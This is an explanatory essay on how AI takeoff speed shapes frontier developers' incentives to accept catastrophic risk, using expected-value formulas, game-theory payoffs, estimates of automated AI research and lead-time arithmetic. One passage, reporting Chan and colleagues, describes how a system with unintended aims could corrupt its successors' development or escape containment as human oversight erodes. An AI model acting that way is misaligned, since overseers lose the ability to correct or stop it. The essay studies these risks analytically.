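# Takeoff speed and how it shapes developers' incentives to accept AI risk

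## Background: the choice a developer faces

An AI developer, meaning a company or state project that builds frontier AI, can let its systems take over more and more of the work of building their successors, or it can keep people in charge of that work for longer and use the time for safety research. Its rivals face the same choice, and none of them knows for certain what the others will do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement calling for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

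How much risk a self-interested developer will accept in this position depends partly on how fast the process would run once it got going.

### Takeoff and related terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts at AI research to far exceeding them at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. "Fast" here means months or less, and "slow" means several years or more. Which is more likely is still disputed.

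The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Good's phrase for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, a definition that excludes slow takeoffs.

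The mechanism is a feedback loop in which each generation of AI systems helps produce the next one sooner. Each generation can do more research tasks, and do them faster and better, which in effect gives the developer a larger research staff. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

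Developers have already begun to automate AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes full recursive self-improvement as a system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says that the company is "not there yet". But Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. Chan and colleagues cite later Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

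With automation increasing gradually like this, there may be no single day on which a developer decides to go ahead. Conitzer models the decision as pressing a button, but calls that a convenient abstraction and adds that people could make the decision more clear-cut by defining a red line. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm instead picks a speed between a full pause and an all-out race, and can change it at any time. The choice between going ahead and holding back is still the easiest place to start.

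One risk a developer faces is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, at worst permanently. Chan and colleagues describe how automated research could lead to this. As people do less of the work, they lose the opportunities and expertise to find faults in it, and a system with aims its makers did not intend could corrupt the development of its successors or escape its containment. The developer might also gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Most leads in business are far smaller, and the firm in second place carries on and often catches up.

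### When going ahead pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reduces a contest between two states to three outcomes: a player wins safely, loses safely, or suffers a catastrophe along with everyone else. The same outcomes can describe a race between companies. A player that loses safely may still benefit from the winner's technology, so the paper lets the value of losing safely range from nothing to the full value of winning. A developer's choice should therefore depend on how much more it gains by winning than by losing safely, which may be much less than the total value of the technology.

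Let coming second count as zero. The prize, V, is what the developer gains on top of that by being first with an AI that stays under control. The catastrophe cost, D, is what the developer itself loses if control is lost, whoever caused it. (Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the same two letters.) Suppose that the developer comes first if it goes ahead and second if it holds back, and that the chance of catastrophe is P in the one case and Q in the other. Going ahead is then worth (1 − P) × V − P × D, and holding back is worth −Q × D. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for going ahead:

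(1 − P) × V > (P − Q) × D

Going ahead is worthwhile for a developer when the chance of keeping control, multiplied by the gain over coming second, exceeds the developer's own contribution to risk, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe. That contribution is P − Q, where P is the probability of catastrophe if the developer goes ahead and Q is the probability if it holds back. It can be far smaller than the total risk, P.

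Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100 to the developer, a catastrophe would be a loss of 500, and going ahead carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose first that no rival would build such a system and that the developer values a world without one at zero. The full 30 percent risk then counts against going ahead. The expected gain is 0.7 × 100 = 70 and the expected loss is 0.3 × 500 = 150, so the developer holds back.

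If a rival will go ahead regardless, with a 29 percent risk of its own, holding back lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 29. The developer then weighs an added expected loss of 0.01 × 500 = 5 against an expected gain of 70, so it goes ahead. The technology is as dangerous as before, but to deter the developer, the catastrophe would now have to be 70 times as bad as the prize is good, rather than a little over twice as bad.

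The developer goes ahead because doing so has an expected value of −80, compared with −145 for holding back. Both are worse than the zero it would have had if neither developer had gone ahead.

How far the rival's risk excuses the developer's own depends on how the two risks combine. Conitzer describes two extremes. At one, the risks add up, so each developer contributes its full share whatever the other does. At the other, recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, no matter who starts it, so a second attempt adds no risk. Conitzer suspects that the right model lies in between. For example, the two developers might fail independently, each with a 30 percent chance. The combined risk is then 51 percent, 21 points more than if only one went ahead. With the same values for the prize and the catastrophe, the developer's expected gain from going ahead is 0.49 × 100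 = 49 and its expected loss is 0.21 × 500 = 105, so it should hold back even though its rival does not. "The risk is there anyway" is a good argument only to the extent that the developers would fail for the same reasons, or that whoever comes first shuts the others out, so that one developer's risk replaces another's.

The comparison also leaves out most of the harm, because D covers only what the developer would suffer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, a disaster costs each firm only its future profits. They note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took account of the losses to society.

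### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The comparison so far assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed. In practice the rival is making the same comparison. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, has two standard games that fit this situation.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, recount. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent. Conitzer gives a version for AI in which a developer gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, and each process that anyone starts does an expected 0.75 of damage to both developers. The damage adds up. A's payoff comes first in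 each cell:

| | B goes ahead | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes ahead** | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| **A holds back** | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

A gains 1 by going ahead and loses 0.75 from its own contribution in either column, so it goes ahead whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with −0.5, when both could have had zero by holding back. A promise to hold back would not help much, because each would gain by breaking it.

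People usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios uses the term in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify this idea as a central tenet of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do with their minds. They reject that case, arguing among other things that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

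The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after rabbits gets nothing. In Conitzer's version for AI, the gain is still 1 but the expected damage is 1.5, and a second process adds nothing to it:

| | B goes ahead | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes ahead** | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
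| **A holds back** | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Here A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B holds back, A's contribution is the full 1.5, which is more than it stands to gain, so A holds back too. If B goes ahead, A's contribution is zero, so A goes ahead and gains 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but both developers prefer restraint. They lack assurance about each other, so ways of checking what a rival is doing are more valuable than they would be if each wanted to cheat anyway. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and argue that it describes competition between states to build superintelligence. In their view, the usual reasons for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

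Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the loss from a catastrophe compares with the benefit of accelerating. Abraham and colleagues consider two countries that can each accelerate or not, where acceleration by either imposes a catastrophe loss on both. Suppose accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, and first place is worth 80 more than second. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, before subtracting the shared loss. If that loss is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 16, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too, so fear of catastrophe is not enough by itself to stop a race already under way. This result depends on the strong assumption that both countries have the same view of the benefits and risks.

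According to the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of losing control passes 10 percent. For a developer whose rival is holding back, 10 percent is also the point where the expected gain from going ahead (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9).

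### What takeoff speed can change

Speed does not appear in the comparison directly. It acts through the prize, the risk and the time available.

A three-month lead may be worth little in a takeoff that lasts five years, because the rival reaches each level of capability soon afterwards. If the takeoff lasts only three months, the leader could complete it before the rival begins. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Because a faster takeoff can make a lead more valuable, it can also make a developer willing to accept more risk to gain one.

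Faster automated research is also harder for people to oversee, which raises the chance of losing control. That should make a developer more careful, but only to the extent that its own contribution to that chance rises. If the rival's takeoff would be just as fast and as dangerous, P and Q go up together. If they double to about 60 and 59 percent in the earlier example, the expected gain from going ahead falls from 70 to 40, but the expected cost stays at 5, so the developer still goes ahead.

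A fast takeoff also leaves less time for safety research and, as Chan and colleagues point out, for agreeing with others to slow down. A developer that expects to have no time later has a reason to do this work beforehand, but also a reason to worry that a rival will use the delay to gain a permanent lead.

Some of these effects favor going ahead and others favor holding back, so the net effect of speed depends on their relative sizes. Suppose a developer's rival is holding back, so that the whole risk counts against going ahead, and the loss from a catastrophe is still 500. With a slow takeoff, a prize of 100 and a risk of 10 percent, going ahead has an expected gain of 90 and an expected loss of 50, so the developer goes ahead. If a fast takeoff raises only the risk, to 30 percent, the expected gain is 70 and the expected loss is 150, so the developer holds back. If the fast takeoff also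 triples the prize, the expected gain rises to 210 while the expected loss stays at 150, so the developer goes ahead even though the risk is three times as high as in the slow takeoff.

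## How fast takeoff could be

In the last example, the developer's choice depended on whether takeoff was fast or slow. Takeoff speed depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI systems speed up AI research, but the research gets harder as the easiest improvements run out. If the speed-up is stronger, each advance takes less time than the one before. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for these two effects, and most forecasts of takeoff begin with some version of it.

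### The feedback loop in one equation

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI systems do all of the research. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.

How much this speeds up progress depends on λ, the returns to research labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, some of their effort is wasted, for example because they duplicate each other's work. Progress also slows as ideas get harder to find, and β measures how quickly this happens. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve.

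Chan and colleagues use an equation of this form:

dS/dt = E^λ × S^(1−β)

Here dS/dt is the speed at which S rises, and E is the amount of research effort. Full automation makes E proportional to S, so S can take its place. Dividing both sides by S then gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. As S rises, growth speeds up if r is greater than 1 (λ is larger than β) and slows down if r is less than 1.

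These examples assume β is 1. If r is 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 15 percent longer than the one before, so AI keeps improving but more and more slowly. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes about 24 percent less time than the last, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays that high. Eventually r must fall below 1 because AI will run into computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

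The equation treats a more capable researcher as equal to some larger number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, the equation underestimates the value of gains in capability.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field progressed with how fast its research effort grew. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three subfields of AI and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current figure, nine doublings take about 17 months.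 By then, progress that now takes a year takes about five weeks.

This calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when automated researchers first take over from people. The jump could be large. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI uses to run its models could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

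However, the estimates of r are very uncertain. Of Ho and Whitfill's three 90 percent intervals, only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The others run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and another computer vision estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6).

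The historical estimates may also be too high. The supply of computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help mainly at large scale. The estimates may therefore attribute to software some gains that depended on more chips. In a takeoff too quick for chip production to keep up, r would be lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would make r higher.

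### What could hold the loop back

Even if r is well above 1, progress will accelerate only if nothing else holds up the research. Computing power for experiments could be a bottleneck. The limited evidence suggests that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they must. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but these may reveal little about what works at the frontier.

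Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the internet will not supply enough new data to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Developers have partly got around this in mathematics and coding by having models learn from whether their own attempts succeed. The same method suits AI research, where an agent can test a change quickly, better than biology, where experiments are slower and more expensive.

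Tasks that only people can do are another obstacle. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people still had to do the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only ten times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In theory, automation that advances quickly enough can overcome this problem, but Chan and colleagues point out that there is no data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will matter.

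Finally, a training run can take three months or more. In the calculation above, the third doubling of software efficiency takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. To keep up that pace, developers would need much shorter training runs, much larger gains from each run, or ways to improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

The equation above leaves out such delays and treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain fed back into research at once. If r is above 1, S then reaches infinity by a definite date, about 19 months after the start in the example. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that S cannot reach infinity in a finite time if there is a minimum to the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. This holds no matter how much each trip around the loop adds.

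Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly accelerate while automation shortens the self-improvement loop, continue at a steady but very fast exponential rate once the loop can get no shorter, and then level off near some limit. The speed of takeoff would then depend heavily on the minimum generation time, which is the shortest time one pass through the loop can take. Some loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software that surrounds it, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing new chipmaking machines can take decades. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times.

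### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic found that the share of its model research that AI completes with little supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. To measure this, it sorted the research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that the company published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot see which tasks remain to be automated.

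How much automation speeds up research depends on more than the share of work automated. If the automated 26 percent took no time and people did the remaining 74 percent as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people supervise closely.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output does not necessarily mean research is eight times as fast. For example, if coding took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, their work overall would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

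In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive on average. The company estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take a boost roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both figures and guesses that speeding up staff about fivefold would double progress. If that is right, a true fourfold boost would already have had a dramatic effect.

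The most direct evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

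The estimate depends a good deal on method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace under different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that the figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

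A doubling of the pace also doesn't prove that r is above 1, because a new training method can speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but its 80 percent figure for AI's contribution is tentative. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

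Developers and evaluators may have trouble telling when they reach it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on METR's tasks, near the limit of what METR could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

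### Takeoff before full automation

The calculation of r above assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress could sustain its own acceleration while people still do some of the research. In Tadepalli's model, that depends on both AI's capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency, meaning how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

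An intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the number of automated researchers grows, but progress is held up by the tasks that people still have to do. Improving only capability lets automated researchers take on more tasks, but the same number of them must cover all of those tasks.

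Tadepalli gives each a score that, like r, must exceed 1. The score for efficiency is essentially r, except that it measures how efficiently models run rather than how efficiently developers can train them. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency has recently grown by about 0.92 a year and research staff by about 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of 1.07.

The capability score of 3.45 comes from METR's time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that a model completes with 50 percent probability. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before.

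Both scores are above 1, but the efficiency score is only just above it, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli cautions against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor and too dated to support such an estimate. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more reliable. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

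The model leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could prevent an explosion. It also gives no special role to AI with better research judgment than any human, which could make an explosion more likely.

### Forecasts of takeoff

Research judgment is central to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a detailed forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The model's first stage ends with an automated coder, a system that could replace a developer's entire coding staff. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. At that point AI can do all AI research. In the final stage, AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

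In this model, faster coding eventually stops helping much. When code is plentiful but computing power is limited, progress depends on taste, the ability to choose the right experiments. In the median case, better taste alone does not produce an explosion, because each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get faster.

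Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, used it to estimate the time from an automated coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26 percent chance that this takes less than a year and a 43 percent chance that it takes less than three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. Takeoff as defined in the background starts somewhat after the automated coder arrives, so the chance that it lasts less than a year should be at least as high.

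The group says that data support only some of the inputs behind these numbers and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, trusts the model's estimates of takeoff speed less than its estimates of when AI will reach particular milestones.

The AI Futures Project's latest revision, from mid-2026, accounts for the time needed to train a model before software improvements can take effect. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's analysis would suggest. One author also gave a 25 percent chance that other delays would prevent a takeoff of less than six months.

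The group judged at the time that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put progress several months ahead of that scenario. So informed observers disagree even about how fast AI is improving now.

A much simpler model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has 8 inputs instead of 33. Kwa, its author, assumes that AI never takes over all of the research and that the tasks left to people limit how fast the rest can go. Even so, in the median simulation AI does more than 99 percent of AI research by about 2032, and in most simulations research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. The model forecasts when automation will arrive rather than how long takeoff will last, and Kwa notes that superhuman research taste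 could make takeoff faster. Even without an intelligence explosion, a few years of ordinary growth in computing power and automation could make AI far more capable.

### The older debate

In 2008, long before any of these measurements existed, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff speed on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that a single project could improve its AI so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind, perhaps within weeks or even hours. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) drew on human evolution to support this view. Human brains are only a few times as large as chimpanzee brains but can do vastly more, which suggests that modest improvements to a mind can make it far more capable.

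The central estimates of r somewhat support Yudkowsky's claim about returns. There is less support for the idea of a takeoff within hours, because frontier AI now depends on enormous data centers and months-long training runs, and companies have automated their research step by step.

Hanson thought that progress would come from many small innovations spread across many firms, which would copy from and trade with one another. The whole economy might eventually grow much faster, as it did after the rise of farming and again after the rise of industry, but no single project would get far ahead. So far the leading developers have stayed close together, and the AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models only about seven months behind the frontier. But research is more concentrated than Hanson expected, with a few companies now doing much of the crucial work using general-purpose models.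 A fast takeoff could also happen entirely within a seven-month lead.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be slower. He expected someone to build AI that is quite good at AI research before anyone builds AI that is extremely good at it, so the acceleration should begin early and build up. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than any in history.

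The steady rise of automation at Anthropic fits Christiano's reasoning about AI research, but his prediction about world output looks less secure. Because AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, companies may automate it before most other work. Takeoff could then begin while the world economy is still growing by a few percent a year.

### The range of speeds a developer could expect

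A rough calculation shows how much the speed of takeoff depends on unknown quantities. It assumes that takeoff requires five years of software progress at today's pace, or about a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, though the true amount could be much smaller or larger. It also assumes that β is 1, that the supply of chips stays fixed, and that AI does all of the research from the start.

| Assumption | Length of takeoff |
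|---|---|
| r is 0.8 | more than 13 years |
| r is 1 | 5 years |
| r is 1.4 until progress is ten times as fast as today, then levels off at that pace | about 19 months |
| r is 1.4, full automation at once makes progress five times as fast, and the pace levels off at fifty times today's | about 4 months |

If r is 1.4, takeoff takes more than four times as long without an initial fivefold jump in research speed as with one. A developer therefore needs to know how much full automation would immediately speed up research, as well as whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards. More chips would considerably shorten the slower takeoffs, while a limit on how short the feedback loop can get would lengthen the fastest one.

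An informed developer could reasonably expect takeoff to last anywhere from a few months to more than a decade. Counting from the automated coder, Lifland gives a 30 percent chance that it takes less than a year and a 40 percent chance that it takes three years or more. A takeoff of days or weeks would require training and experiments to become far quicker than they are now, or to matter much less. To rule out a takeoff of months, a developer would need good evidence that computing power or something else will hold research back, and so far the evidence is mixed.

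Developers may also disagree about takeoff speed because each knows more about its own research than about anyone else's. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Two well-informed companies could therefore combine the same public evidence with different private knowledge and prepare for very different takeoffs.

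## How a faster takeoff enlarges the winner's prize

In 2011, the researchers Shulman and Armstrong argued that in a fast takeoff, a lead of a few months could let one state dominate the rest. A government might work to gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, then use that AI to set off an intelligence explosion. A rival that trailed by only months could then be many technological generations behind until it had its own intelligence explosion.

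The number of generations matters because a military that is slightly behind can usually still defend itself. A state with older drones, for example, can use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of many generations was much more likely than a lead of any single generation to let a state safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

### What a four-month lead amounts to

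Suppose a developer is four months ahead when its AI takes over all of its research, and progress immediately becomes ten times as fast as today. By the time the rival reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made as much progress as 40 months would bring at today's pace. Since software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, the leader's software is then about 470 times as efficient as the rival's.

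In a slow takeoff, full automation might raise the pace of progress to only 1.5 times today's. The leader then makes six months' worth of progress at today's pace before the rival also reaches full automation, by which time the leader's software is about 2.5 times as efficient as the rival's. The table assumes, as before, that takeoff requires five years of progress at today's pace.

| Pace during takeoff | Length of takeoff | Leader's progress when the rival starts, at today's pace | Share of takeoff completed |
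|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 40 months | 6 months | 10% |
| 10 times today's | 6 months | 40 months | 67% |
| 20 times today's | 3 months | 60 months | 100% |

Above 15 times today's pace, the leader finishes before the rival begins.

The lead grows more slowly if the pace climbs gradually. If r is 1.4 and progress starts at today's pace, the leader's first four months produce only about 4.6 months' worth of progress at that pace. After about 15 months, the leader is moving ten times as fast as today and is ahead by about 20 months of progress at today's pace. If each developer levels off at ten times today's pace, the gap eventually widens to 40 months. The rival stays four calendar months behind throughout, so it could easily underestimate the lead at the start.

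A four-month lead is realistic. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The top company's lead over its closest rival may be smaller, because several companies build closed models. It could also be larger than public releases suggest, because companies use new models internally first.

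### What first and second place are worth

The prize, V, grows if the winner gets more or the runner-up gets less. Suppose AI will be worth a total of 400 to two developers. In a slow takeoff, the winner gets 250 and the runner-up, whose product is nearly as good, gets 150. In a fast takeoff, the winner gets 350 and the runner-up gets 50. The prize is three times as large in the fast takeoff, 300 instead of 100, although the technology is worth the same in total.

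A worse second place also makes a catastrophe seem less bad by comparison. A catastrophe that leaves the developer at −350 is 500 worse than second place in the slow takeoff but only 400 worse in the fast one. If the rival would finish safely were the developer to hold back, Q is zero and the condition for going ahead simplifies to P < V / (V + D). The developer will accept a risk of up to 17 percent in the slow takeoff and up to 43 percent in the fast one.

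Governments may care more about avoiding second place than about winning first. Shulman and Armstrong expected some states to race because they wanted complete power and others because they did not trust their rivals with it. If a government values domination by a rival at −300 and a catastrophe at −350, it will accept a risk of up to 93 percent to win the same first place, worth 350. The acceptable risk is this high because the government sees domination and catastrophe as almost equally bad. *Against racing to AGI* points out that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance, and a government that agreed would accept much less risk.

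### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Shulman compared AI with nuclear weapons in a 2009 report, *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. His later paper with Armstrong uses the nuclear record to gauge how long a lead might last. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, with gaps of three to eight years, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. With a large enough speed-up, similar gaps in AI would let the leader make its monopoly permanent, with far less sacrifice than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1949.

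Today's AI leads are much shorter than that. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, close to the gap between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs.

Nuclear history is less useful for predicting how much risk leaders will accept. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. Leaders therefore never had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a substantial risk that building it would destroy the world.

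Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, and nuclear powers protect their allies, so other states can tolerate another country getting nuclear weapons. A country that sets off an intelligence explosion puts every other state at risk of an accident or of domination by that country.

They also thought such an agreement would be harder to reach. AI has enormous peaceful uses, so restricting it means giving up benefits now to avoid a distant and uncertain danger. AI research is also harder to inspect for, because it needs only skilled people and computers rather than the rare materials and specialized equipment that nuclear weapons require. States can punish a nuclear violation afterwards, but a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore any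 sanctions.

Verification now looks somewhat easier than it did in 2011, because frontier AI requires huge data centers. *Against racing to AGI* notes that these are relatively easy to monitor, although more efficient algorithms could reduce the amount of hardware developers need.

Enforcement is still a problem, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how it could get worse during a pause. In the model, two countries stop improving their AI but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it waits two years, it needs less than six months, so the leader has less time to notice and respond. With payoffs chosen for illustration, both countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring only during the first 19 months of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

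### Whether the leader can keep its lead

The lead-time arithmetic assumes that the leader keeps its improvements to itself. MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013) quotes a reply from Hanson to Miller, an economist. Hanson expected "a whole AI industry" in which each firm makes a small part of the product and has several competitors even for that part. A firm four months ahead would then be ahead only in its own part, so the industry could take off quickly without giving any single firm a large prize.

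This describes the supply of chips and data centers better than it describes the models. A frontier developer buys much of its hardware from others, and a supplier with few competitors could take some of the prize by charging more. But most of the software feedback loop runs inside a single company.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader does not need more research power than the rest of the world combined to gain a decisive advantage, because it can use everything its rivals publish and keep its own discoveries secret. He imagined AI changing the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. During the industrial era, he argued, a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world. For instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a takeoff 10 to 100 times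 faster, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years, and technology projects quite often have leads that long.

Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to increase only slightly, because the people and institutions would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff.

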